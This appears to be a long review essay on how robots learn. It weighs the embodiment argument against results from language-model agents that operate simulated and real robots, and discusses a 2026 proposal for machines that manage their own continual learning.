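A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anybody recorded robot movements before engineers needed them. Teleoperation is a poor substitute, according to Lei and colleagues, because it is expensive and requires skilled operators. The delay between the operator and the robot also encourages slow, cautious movements, which the robot then learns.

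Robots probably need better ways of learning from their data as well as more of it. Physical Intelligence trained the first pi0 model, from 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, close to the 11,000 hours that a three-year-old has been awake. A three-year-old can handle a far wider range of objects than pi0 could, even though pi0 had also been trained on web data.

Some methods already need far fewer demonstrations. According to TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day*, a real robot arm learned 1,000 tasks in under 24 hours from one demonstration each, by breaking actions into simpler phases and reusing knowledge from earlier tasks. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a new task without hundreds of demonstrations, but little evidence that it can then do the task reliably, such as 250 times without a mistake.

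Other engineers use recordings of people, which are much cheaper because they need no robot. Yang and colleagues have the robot practise in "imagination", inside a learned model of the world. This avoids the danger, hardware costs and scene resetting of physical practice, but the robot can learn things that don't work in reality if the model has errors.

### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

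Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and helped launch the Cog project, thinks much of this data is the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he predicted that today's humanoids would not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars being spent on their training. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

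He argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and text relied on decades of work on how to capture the right signal, such as a good sound recording. For dexterity, he thinks the right signal includes touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and a person with numb fingertips can take about four times as long to light a match. Video of people at work doesn't record what their fingers feel, and engineers have no comparable tradition of collecting touch data. He concludes that more video will not make robots dexterous.

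A robot may not need the same signal as a person. A robotics expert told Scientific American that they had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks from vision alone, and the expert admitted to having "wildly underestimated" such robots. RL-100's policies also work without touch sensors. A person would feel the nut come off the bolt, but the robot has to detect this from a tiny tilt in its camera's view.

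These results count against the claim that such tasks require touch. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's prediction about video, because the robots learned from recordings of people steering them, often hundreds of times per task. Those recordings include the robot's own movements, unlike a video of human hands. Vision also has limits, since a camera can show a nut tilting but not a key at the bottom of a full bag, which most people can find by feel.

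Some companies are adding touch for this reason. City News Service's *Robot Targets Hazardous Jobs, Emergency Response* describes a robot from the Shanghai company JIAYI that uses touch feedback to unzip a bag with an ordinary zip, and that can grip a potato chip without breaking it. These were company demonstrations without published success rates, so they show only that the robot can do these things sometimes. A more ambitious project, a "robot kindergarten", opened in Beijing on 1 September 2026. There, a maker of touch sensors and a team led by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton let robots learn through touch and trial and error (Zhang, 2026, *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*). The project is too new to show whether this approach works.

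Brooks is probably right that touch will matter for the finest and least visible handling, but he seems to have underestimated how much robots could do with cameras. His prediction is also narrower than it sounds, because he expects many robots to be called humanoids in fifteen years but thinks they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people.

### What reliability and breadth say about cognition

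Reliability is weak evidence of human-like cognition, since simple machines such as vending machines can also be very reliable. How a robot recovers from disturbances is better evidence. When people pulled at the towel, pushed the block or turned the nut the wrong way, RL-100's policies still succeeded in an average of 96% of cases. This is useful flexibility within a task. But a person who found a hole in the towel might put it aside and fetch another, and no RL-100 policy can represent that choice.

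Reliability matters much more to the claim that useful machines will soon be practical. If a robot can learn a factory job from about 14 hours of demonstrations and practice, and then do it with almost no failures, many companies would buy it even if it could do nothing else.

Breadth is more relevant to cognition than reliability, because a person uses what they learned in one task to learn the next. A network with enough memory could store a thousand skills separately, so the number of demonstrations and practice attempts needed to learn a new task would be a better measure of this than the number of tasks learned. RL-100's robots needed an average of about 1,100 per task, and because each policy was trained from scratch, a ninth task would probably take about as many. An adult who had never folded a cardboard box would need only a few tries, because they have handled other objects for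 decades.

Vision-language-action models could in principle do the same, and the robot that learned from single demonstrations is a step in that direction. A more convincing experiment would teach one robot a long series of unrelated tasks to RL-100's standard of reliability and count the attempts each one took. If the hundredth task took ten attempts instead of a thousand, and the robot could still do the first, it would be learning cumulatively, as developmental roboticists have hoped robots would since 2000.

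## Language-model agents that operate robots without robot training

A robot can also do a new task without practising it if the robot is operated by a general language model, trained mainly on text, code and pictures. The model reads the robot's sensors, writes commands and checks the results. Roboticists call such a system a robot-use agent.

These agents skip the stage that developmental roboticists consider essential, in which a learner moves its arms and drops toys to see what happens. Their results are therefore relevant to an old argument that a system without a body will not gain human-like cognition.

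### The embodiment argument

The University of Sheffield made a strong version of the claim in a press release titled *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition unless connected to real world through robots*. The release publicized a review by Tony Prescott and Stuart Wilson, *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics* (2023). The review's abstract is milder, presenting robots as a useful test bed for models of how the parts of a brain work together. Wilson went further in the press release, predicting that the next breakthroughs in AI will come from imitating more closely how brains develop and evolve.

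Giulio Sandini and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*, give a fuller argument. Sandini helped to create iCub. Together, the two papers suggest an argument with six premises:

1. Animal brains are layered systems for controlling bodies.
2. Human cognition is personal knowledge, which an agent gains by acting. Sandini and colleagues contrast it with intelligence, which deals in impersonal facts such as E = mc². In their example, a chair is a 3D shape for AI, but for a system with cognition it is something to sit on.
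3. Acting well requires prospection, which means simulating an action mentally to judge its effects before doing it.
4. Prospection requires an internal model of one's own body.
5. Nobody is born with a finished body model. Babies build it by moving and by touching themselves, starting in the womb.
6. A network that learns from a fixed collection of data learns passively. It picks up correlations and loses track of causes.

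The conclusion is that a system that has never had a body will not gain human-like cognition.

Premise 2 settles much of this by definition. If "cognition" means knowledge gained through a body, a system without a body cannot have it, but an engineer cannot infer from this what the system can do. The argument is more interesting if "cognition" means a set of abilities, and it then depends on the later premises.

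There is good evidence that people simulate their actions. For example, imagined movements follow some of the same regular patterns as real ones. But even if a robot needs a body model, it doesn't have to develop one as a baby does, because its manufacturer can look up details such as the length of its arm.

Sandini and colleagues also accept that a baby's basic brain architecture comes from its genes, not learning, and that engineers may need different tools to supply it. If engineers can supply an architecture that took evolution millions of years to produce, there is no obvious reason they could not also supply what a child learns in three years.

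The argument also has no positive example, since no robot has gained human-like cognition through its body. Sandini and colleagues, like Stefik and Price, complain that researchers in their field study skills in isolation.

### Can there be thought without senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects a related premise, that thinking requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), he argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without being able to sense anything. Such a being might do arithmetic, or reflect that it exists. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think.

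This argument concerns what is possible. It doesn't show that any language model thinks, and a being that knew only arithmetic would be a poor example of human-like cognition. A common objection, which Stevan Harnad made in 1990, is that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would find unfamiliar words defined by other unfamiliar words. The doubt that a model can understand "heavy" without lifting anything is a version of this objection.

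But in most text, unlike in a dictionary, people describe things they have lifted, so it contains a lot of information about weight. A model could learn from it that a full kettle is heavier than an empty one and should be carried upright.

Some children with spinal muscular atrophy never crawl or walk, yet they usually develop normal intelligence, so intelligence does not seem to require the ability to move around. But these children can see, hear and feel, so they are not examples of minds without bodies.

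None of this settles whether knowledge from human records is enough to control a body. Engineers can test that.

### How OpenRUA operates a robot

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial coding agent control of simulated robots. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a command, has a computer run it, and receives the output. The main tests used Claude Code running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The agent had access to ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and send it commands. The prompt contained the task and instructions to find out what robot the agent was operating, do the task and verify the result.

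Chu and colleagues prescribed no procedure, but a typical attempt goes roughly like this:

1. Survey: read the documentation and list the robot's sensors and controls.
2. Observe: save a colour picture and a depth picture, in which every pixel is a distance.
3. Measure: write a program that turns pixels into positions.
4. Act: write a program that moves the arm, often in short steps with sensor readings in between.
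5. Check: take new readings and compare them with the goal. If something went wrong, go back to step 2.

The measuring is fairly simple geometry. In one task the agent had to fit a nut onto a peg, and it used a camera that looked straight down from a height of 2 metres:

height = 2.0 − depth

sideways position = (pixel column − 320) × depth ÷ 579.4

Here 320 is the middle column of the picture and 579.4 is the focal length of the lens in pixels. If a pixel in column 420 has a depth of 1.16 metres, the point is 0.84 metres high and (420 − 320) × 1.16 ÷ 579.4 = 0.20 metres to one side. The agent located the nut and the pegs by keeping only points between 0.825 and 1.3 metres high and grouping neighbouring ones together.

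The agent estimated that the nut's handle was 30.4 millimetres wide. After it closed the gripper, the fingers were 30.35 millimetres apart, which suggested that they were holding the handle. It then lowered the nut in seven short movements and read the force sensor after each one.

The loop also lets the agent correct mistakes. In another task, the gripper missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. The agent had no prewritten routine for recovering from this. It noticed the mistake from a new picture and the gap between the gripper's fingers, measured which way the bottle was lying, picked it up and put it upright in the basket.

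### What the agent started with

The agent had a lot of help. Controllers carried out each movement, and a service usually converted the desired hand position into joint angles, which iCub had to learn to do by babbling. The cameras were exactly calibrated. The agent also received general advice on observing and measuring, and up to six example programs.

The agent could replace some of this itself. In one task with two arms, it wrote its own formulas for calculating hand positions from joint angles, and the results matched the robot's own figures to within half a millimetre. This counts against the embodiment argument, because the agent had a usable model of the body without developing in that body.

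Every attempt started without demonstrations, practice or notes from earlier attempts. Opus 5 may still have had relevant experience, because it had already learned from far more text than any child hears, and Anthropic doesn't publish exactly what its training data included. "Without robot training" here means only that nobody trained the model for these tests.

### Matching the conditions

The agent succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on CaP-Bench, which has seven tasks, such as wiping up a spill or passing an object from one arm to the other. Programs that human experts wrote for the same tasks succeeded in 82.6% of attempts, but they used a more limited interface.

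The agent scored 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' test for memorized movements. Each condition either swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction. The score is not directly comparable with the 12.8% that Chu and colleagues give for the vision-language-action model π0.5, because the agent's figure covers eight conditions and π0.5's covers only six.

| Task set and change | OpenRUA with Opus 5 | π0.5 |
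|---|---|---|
| Object, positions swapped | 98% | 17% |
| Object, instruction changed | 97% | 1% |
| Spatial, positions swapped | 98% | 20% |
| Spatial, instruction changed | 100% | 1% |
| Goal, positions swapped | 79% | 38% |
| Goal, instruction changed | 79% | 0% |
| Average of these six | 91.8% | 12.8% |
| Longer tasks, positions swapped | 80% | Not reported |
| Longer tasks, instruction changed | 65% | Not reported |
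| Average of all eight | 87.0% | Not reported |

On the shared conditions, the gap is even larger, at 91.8% against 12.8%. However, Chu and colleagues took π0.5's results from another paper. Their agent also had up to 500 turns and four hours for each attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if the goal condition held at any moment.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 36.7% of attempts with changed positions and 23.3% with a changed task, an average of 30%. That would still leave a gap of about 60 points. The same model scored 98.3% when nothing had changed, so much of the gap comes from π0.5's weakness outside its training conditions.

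Robot training still gives better results when it covers the task. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen work, Chu and colleagues' agent completed 28.1% of multi-step tasks of types that don't appear in the benchmark's standard training data. The robot-trained model GR00T N1.5 completed 0.2% of these tasks without demonstrations of them and 42.1% with demonstrations.

The agent's breadth is harder to dismiss, because it operated single arms, pairs of arms and a mobile kitchen robot with the same weights, whereas RL-100 needed a separately trained policy for each task.

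### What was simulated and what was real

All of OpenRUA's results come from simulators. Simulated time stopped while the model computed its next command, so a falling glass would have stopped in mid-air. The sensor data were also cleaner than data from real cameras. Chu and colleagues say experiments on physical robots are needed.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence about real robots, but their system, MotorMind, generates short movement commands instead of code. A fast general model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next proposes each movement, such as "move forward by 12.20mm", and an ordinary controller carries it out. In separate calls, the same model plans the task, watches for mistakes and checks whether each step worked.

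On a real arm, the system put a blue cube, some corn or a battery into a bowl or a box in 114 of 120 attempts (95%). In half of those attempts, a person moved or replaced objects while the robot was working. This is good evidence that a model with no robot training can control a robot in a changing scene, but weak evidence about difficult work, because putting a small object into an open container is one of the easiest things a robot arm does.

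### Speed and cost

MotorMind took an average of 223 seconds per attempt on ordinary LIBERO tasks in simulation, while the trained π0.5 took 5.9 seconds. When Li and colleagues switched to a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, success rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, but the robot became even slower.

OpenRUA was expensive to run. On the longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, Opus 5 cost an average of $13.70 per attempt, or $18.90 per success, at list prices in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better and cost $11.20 per success. Claude Sonnet 5 has a lower price per word but cost $93.30 per success, because it worked for longer and failed three times out of four. Even at $11.20 per success, a household robot that did 100 such jobs a day would cost more than $1,100 a day to run.

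An agent could avoid much of this by saving a program that works and running it again. ASPIRE, which Chu and colleagues compare with their own system, builds a library of skills this way and scored 81.0% on CaP-Bench with an older model. OpenRUA discards its programs after each attempt.

### How the agents fail

Fine physical control causes more trouble than deciding what to do. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as it sent numerical commands to robots across 12 benchmarks. Astra had to state the purpose of each action and judge whether the action had achieved it. Using a model to judge itself is risky, but Astra's judgments of success or failure matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 400 actions.

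Grasping was the most common problem. About three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. In nearly one in ten failed grasps, the agent tried to lift or carry something it had already dropped. Tight insertions failed mainly because of poor alignment. Collisions were more common in cluttered scenes.

The agent often recovered from failed actions. Half of its successful attempts included at least one, and it eventually corrected 58% of its failures overall, but only about a third of its alignment errors.

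Du and colleagues also report that choosing the wrong object accounted for 0.2% of failed actions. They compared each action with the purpose Astra had stated, so if Astra misread the instruction and then carried out its own mistaken plan, the action would not count as a wrong choice.

Some failures were due more to the tests than to the agent. In 14 of OpenRUA's failed attempts, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped. The test required more than 140 millimetres, but the instruction did not mention this. Unstated or contradictory criteria account for 98 of the 413 failures that Chu and colleagues examined. Another 100 were the agent's own errors, such as letting go of an object before the arm had reached its destination.

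Longer tasks are much harder. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on taking apart interlocking puzzles, tidying bookshelves and solving the Tower of Hanoi, in which the robot moves rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 29.2% of first attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 13.8%, although Astra could read exact object positions from the simulator. Opus 5.5's successful attempts at the Tower of Hanoi took 38.5 minutes on average.

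These scores are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that rules or limits they had not fully disclosed affected 89% of Astra's failures. Also, the reported score for Opus 5.5 with two attempts allowed is 35.9%, but the counts of successes in the paper give about 32%.

Astra solved half of the standard Tower of Hanoi boards within two attempts when it had a simple gripper, but only 9% of boards when it had a hand with fingers. This is only weak evidence that the hand was harder to manage than the puzzle, because the two sets of boards also differ in other ways.

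### Reasoning in unfamiliar games

General models have improved much faster at abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which does not depend on the company that made the model, and 99.9% in a set-up with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference comes from the set-up rather than from progress. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models. The foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

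Either score counts against the premise that passive training yields only correlations, because a player that could not learn from the effects of its own actions would do badly at these games. But the games don't require gripping anything, and a model that can work out a game's hidden rules may still close a robot's gripper beside a mug instead of around it.

### General cognition or borrowed knowledge?

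On one reading, these systems have acquired a good part of general cognition without a childhood or a body. They operated robots they had not been trained on, invented ways to measure things, and noticed mistakes and sometimes fixed them. Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games.

On the other reading, the agents relied on other people's bodily experience. People with bodies wrote the text that explains how bottles fall over, and engineers designed the cameras, the controllers and the geometry. The agents could skip a childhood of learning through a body because many people had already had one and recorded what they learned.

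Most of the results are about equally likely under both interpretations, so they hardly help to choose between them. For example, a general thinker would be expected to succeed at stacking blocks, as would a system that had read everything people have written about blocks.

The source of a machine's knowledge makes little difference to the claim that it can match a person's abilities. People also get knowledge from others, and an adult who learned geometry from a textbook still knows geometry.

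The source of the agent's knowledge matters more for the embodiment argument. If the claim is that every thinking system must grow up in its own body, OpenRUA is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger the more human-like one considers the agent's abilities. If the claim is only that somebody must have had a body, no system that learned from human records could refute it. The Sheffield press release's title states only one requirement, a connection to the real world through robots, which MotorMind had. OpenRUA and MotorMind fit much less well with Wilson's prediction that breakthroughs will come from imitating development.

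On either reading, OpenRUA's agent does not learn the way a person does. A person would fit the hundredth nut faster than the first, but the agent started each nut without drawing on its earlier attempts.

### What would separate the two readings

The two readings differ on situations that the records do not cover, and there are hints in favour of each. ARC-AGI-3 favours general ability because its games were new to the models, although the people who designed them may have drawn on familiar ideas. OpenRUA's failures slightly favour the other reading. In the largest group, 140 of the 413, the agent ran out of time or turns while coping with undocumented behaviour, such as a freezer door that closed by itself. Nobody tested how well people would have coped using the same controls.

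A better experiment would use a simulated world with physical rules that nobody has experienced. For example, objects might grow heavier the longer someone holds them, and surfaces might be slippery in only one direction. Agents and people would operate the same robot without being told the rules. The agents would keep their notes between attempts, and the researchers would count how many attempts each agent or person needed to succeed reliably. The same tasks under ordinary physics would serve as the control.

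If the agents' ability is general, they should do badly in the strange world at first, then catch up in about as many attempts as people need. If it is borrowed, they should match people under ordinary physics but fall far behind in the strange world, because their expectations would keep misleading them. People's expectations would mislead them too, so the agents have to be compared with people, not with a perfect score.

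Success would still not rule out the borrowing view, because the model could have learned how to experiment from human records. Ruling that out would require training a new model on text without descriptions of people handling things, and then testing whether it could learn to operate a robot from its own attempts. This would be very expensive, and traces of physical experience would probably remain in the text, because nearly everything people write draws on it, even the use of "grasp" to mean "understand".

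## A 2026 proposal for machines that learn on their own

OpenRUA's agent began every task with no memory of its earlier attempts. Most AI systems have a related limit, because their developers train a model, release it and leave its weights unchanged until they build the next version. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. In their view, developers have outsourced learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the training methods and check the results.

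Emmanuel Dupoux is a cognitive scientist who studies how infants acquire language, Yann LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks, and Jitendra Malik is a leading researcher in computer vision. They propose a machine that would manage its own learning, as a child does. They did not build the machine or run an experiment, and they call their design a blueprint that needs substantial further work. Nobody can yet answer the six questions for it, but other people's results are relevant to whether it is needed, whether anyone could afford it and how soon it might work.

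### Learning by watching and learning by doing

The first component, System A, learns by observation. It takes a piece of experience x, and a procedure G turns x into an input and a target that the system should predict from it:

(input, target) = G(x)

System A then adjusts its weights θ to minimize

average of L(f_θ(input), target)

where f_θ is the network and L measures the error. The network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's head-camera video is an example. There, x is a pair of frames, G hides 90% of the second frame, and L is the squared error of the predicted pixels.

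Babies learn a lot this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces and lost much of their ability with monkey faces. System A has two weaknesses: somebody has to choose the data and write G, and it cannot easily tell causes from correlations. If a toy's light comes on whenever its lid opens, a learner that only watches can't tell whether the light opens the lid.

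System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy π that maximizes

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. As with the crane, γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and opening the lid is worth 1, a child who opens it with the third action scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who needs eleven actions scores 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Infants learn to walk mostly through System B, since they roll and crawl first and don't begin by copying how adults move. System B can learn what causes what, but it needs very many attempts and a clear reward, which is rare in everyday life.

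Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict what an action will do, so System B needs fewer attempts, and System A's prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward. System B can give System A better data by turning the head towards something informative or picking it up. The simulated crane already worked roughly like this, but Tinker and colleagues had fixed in advance how its forward model and its actor would interact.

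### The controller

System M, for meta-control, would take over that job from the engineers. It doesn't process pictures or movements itself. It receives a few summary signals, and its rule for responding to them can be written as

π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

where sᵐ is the current set of signals and aᵐ is the response. Some signals concern the learning itself, such as prediction error or uncertainty. Others come from the body, such as tiredness or pain, or from simple built-in detectors. A newborn's preference for faces, for example, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background, according to Dupoux and colleagues. The response is to connect or disconnect the other parts. System M can switch learning on in System A, let System B act, or replay something from memory.

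During sleep, for instance, an animal's brain largely shuts out sensory input and blocks movement while memory and learning continue. Developers of large language models do something cruder by hand. They first train a model to predict text (System A learning) and later train it with rewards (System B learning), always in that order, regardless of what the model is bad at.

Dupoux and colleagues want System M's rules to be fixed from birth. They admit that this seems extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed rule such as "attend to what a trusted person points at" is enough for a child to learn from a teacher, who can then teach almost anything.

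### A toddler with a new toy

Dupoux and colleagues mention a toddler who might explore a new toy, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions or pause to imagine what to do with it. With a box that has a lever and a hidden bear, the three systems might work like this:

1. The toddler sees the box. System A predicts badly what it will do, so uncertainty is high. System M directs the toddler's gaze to the box and switches on learning in System A.
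2. Nobody is demonstrating anything, so System M lets System B act. The toddler bangs the box and shakes it. System A learns that banging makes a noise, and each surprise rewards System B.
3. After a while the noises become predictable and the reward falls. Another child comes over and pulls the lever, and the bear pops up. System M stops the banging and sends the scene to System A, which learns that the lever raises the bear.
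4. System M hands control back to System B, with the raised bear as the goal. The toddler tries several grips until one moves the lever.
5. The toddler gets tired. During a nap, System M shuts out the senses and replays the successful pull from memory, so that both systems can learn from it again.

Step 4 is the hard part of learning by watching. Roboticists usually avoid it by steering the robot themselves, as the RL-100 team did, but that limits how many skills they can teach.

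In this example, watching, acting and remembering all feed one model of the toy, an integration that most developmental robotics lacks. Earlier attempts to integrate abilities include cognitive architectures such as SOAR, which have existed for decades, and game-playing programs such as MuZero, which combine a learned model with planning. MuZero's designers, however, decided when it would learn and when it would plan. In October 2026, *Physical AI* still listed continual improvement in the real world as an open challenge.

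Researchers have built small parts of something like System M. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a controller for language-model agents that uses a summary of the agent's state to pick the response it predicts will work best, with some randomness so that it keeps trying the others. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a program that monitors another network's training and makes limited corrections. Neither combines watching, acting and memory in one learner.

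*TFGN* (2026) goes further and claims, to its authors' knowledge, the first working version of the framework at the scale of a large language model. But it presents the framework as a pairing of Systems A and M, without learning by action. It also omits the details of the architecture, which would make the claim hard for other researchers to check.

### Evolution as an outer loop

The three systems depend on one another from the start. System A needs informative data from System B, System B needs System A's predictions to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals are born with a starting state that works because it evolved. Dupoux and colleagues propose to imitate this with two nested loops.

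The inner loop is one simulated lifetime. A set of numbers φ, which plays the role of genes, specifies the newborn systems:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Systems A and B then learn from their surroundings, step by step, while M stays the same:

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, surroundings)

The outer loop scores the whole life, changes φ to improve the score, and starts another life. People would write only the scoring rule and the simulated environment.

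Each lifetime gives the outer loop just one data point. Suppose φ contains d numbers. The simplest way to find out how to improve them is to change one number at a time and run a life for each change, plus one unchanged life for comparison. Each round then takes d + 1 lives. With 1,000 numbers and 1,000 rounds, the total is about a million lives, in line with the "millions of simulated life cycles" that Dupoux and colleagues expect. More sophisticated methods can use fewer lives, but they become hard to use with large networks.

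The cost of a given number of lives is easy to write down:

total operations = lifetimes × seconds per lifetime × operations per second

The table uses the middle estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the imaginary data centre that performs 10²⁰.

| Simulated lifetimes | Each lasting 3 years | Each lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 10 weeks |
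| 1 million | 30 years | 200 years |
| 1 billion | 30,000 years | 200,000 years |

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of lifetimes, which is much slower than the exponential growth in van Rooij's argument. But simulating a million toddlers would still occupy the whole data centre for 30 years. It would take less than four months with the low estimate of the brain's computation, and 30,000 years with the high one. None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate the toys, the homes and the parents.

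Each generation can start only after the previous one finishes, so more chips would not remove every delay. If a simulated childhood of three years ran 1,000 times faster than real time, it would take about 26 hours. A thousand generations would then take three years, even with a separate computer for every child. Dupoux and colleagues therefore need simulators that are both realistic and very fast, and nobody has one for a world with people in it.

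They suggest starting with simple surroundings and gradually making them more varied. They also point out that a machine could be useful without matching a person, as an adaptable learner in a simpler setting. Building one would be much cheaper, though it would not produce human-like cognition.

### Robots that evolved their own rewards

*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) had already proposed combining evolution with development. Artificial agents would first learn to survive and reproduce, and only then be asked to do anything useful. Kenji Doya, who later worked on the simulated crane, and Tadahiro Taniguchi worried that if researchers judged general intelligence only by scores on many tasks, a set of specialist programs with a switch between them might score highest.

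Unlike Dupoux and colleagues, they could cite an experiment. Small wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents could recharge from battery packs and exchange "genes" by infrared. In a simulated colony, a robot's chance of passing on its genes depended on its battery level, and the genes included the robot's reward functions. Over 40 generations, the robots evolved separate rewards for seeing a battery pack and for seeing another robot. In some colonies, robots that mated only when fully charged coexisted with robots that looked for mates even when their batteries were low.

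This is evidence that an outer loop can discover rewards nobody wrote. But the engineers had supplied the learning method and separate controllers for finding food and for mating, so evolution had to set relatively few numbers. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that an outer loop could discover how to learn a language.

The two proposals also differ in what people would decide. Dupoux and colleagues would write a scoring rule by hand, while Doya and Taniguchi would start with survival and later add human wishes as social rewards, as people do with children and dogs. Both approaches could produce unwelcome results. Dupoux and colleagues note that evolution favoured reproduction, yet animals pursue stand-ins for it, such as play, and sometimes become addicted or harm themselves.

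Doya and Taniguchi accepted that their plan might look like "a daydream", since natural evolution took billions of years. They suggested two shortcuts. Engineers could start from brain mechanisms that already work, and robots could copy what other robots had learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. These shortcuts could save many lifetimes, but the more engineers rely on them, the more the starting state depends on what people already know about learning.

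### Would the proposed tests detect success?

Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing machines with people by how many trials each needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech each needs to learn a language. Unlike most AI benchmarks, these tests measure how much experience a learner needs as well as how skilled it becomes.

Kalaitzidis (2026) objects in *The Evaluation Trap* that the tests measure only the outcome. A machine might learn a new game quickly because its earlier training covered similar games, and it would get the same score as if it had learned by itself. He also points out that a fixed System M cannot revise its own rules, and that the tests would not show whether the machine or its designers had chosen when to switch between ways of learning.

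Kalaitzidis's objection about earlier training is good, and his remedies are practical. Testers could cut off the machine's feedback and see whether its learning stops, or compare it with a machine whose switching people control from outside. He is less convincing when he faults the design for departing from the psychological traditions its authors cite. An engineer could accept a machine that learned a language from as many hours of speech as a child hears, whether or not it learned as those theories describe. Testing how many hours a machine needs can also detect more than he allows, because a system that needed a thousand times as much speech would fail.

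### Why networks forget

A machine that keeps learning has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a network with only two weights:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose both weights start at 0 and the first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights to 1. The second task is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The network now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2.

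The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 solve them, but training on the second task alone does not steer the weights to that solution. If the trainers mix in examples of the first task, a method called replay, the network reaches it. Other methods protect the weights that matter most for old tasks, or freeze the old weights and add new ones, an approach that *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes. Each method has a drawback: replay needs the old data, protected weights can adapt less to new tasks, and added weights make the network larger.

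Recent work has reduced forgetting in language models. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that much of it occurs in the part of the network that scores each possible next word, and mainly affects words that rarely appear in the new text. This makes sense, because each training step raises the score of the word that came next and lowers the scores of the others. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, without using old data. In one test with Korean text, combining the change with replay removed about 80%. These gains are useful, but a learner that lost even a fifth as much every time it learned something would still have forgotten a lot after a few years.

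Google researchers have proposed something closer to System M's naps. According to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, a Turkish news story, their model keeps new information in short-term memory while people use it. During a "sleep" phase, it takes no new input, moves that information into additional weights and practises on examples it has made up.

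In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and other universities reported an experiment in which a model edited its own weights (Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The best edit raised the model's score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and in most sessions the model submitted no edit. Three smaller models either changed nothing or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. It shows that a model can sometimes improve itself once, which is far from learning throughout a lifetime.

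### Do deployed systems really learn nothing?

Most deployed models have fixed weights, and such a model can still do better on later tasks if it can read a record of earlier ones. The agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island, for example, piled up more objects after keeping notes for thirty hours. This counts against Dupoux and colleagues' argument only if learning doesn't have to change the weights, though for a user, a system that remembers last week's mistake and avoids it has learned something.

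*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight combinations of model and agent software in simulated homes. The agents saw a picture and chose each action from a list. Without experience, they completed an average of 8% of the harder tasks, such as tidying a room. The average rose to 35% when they first did two related, simpler tasks and kept a record of them, and to 30% when they kept only a short written summary.

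That is a meaningful gain, but more practice brought no consistent further improvement after the first simple task. Part of the gain may have come from learning how the test worked, because the agents chose fewer impossible actions after practice, and every action on an object followed the same three-step pattern. Practice on unrelated tasks would help to separate learning about the test from learning about housework.

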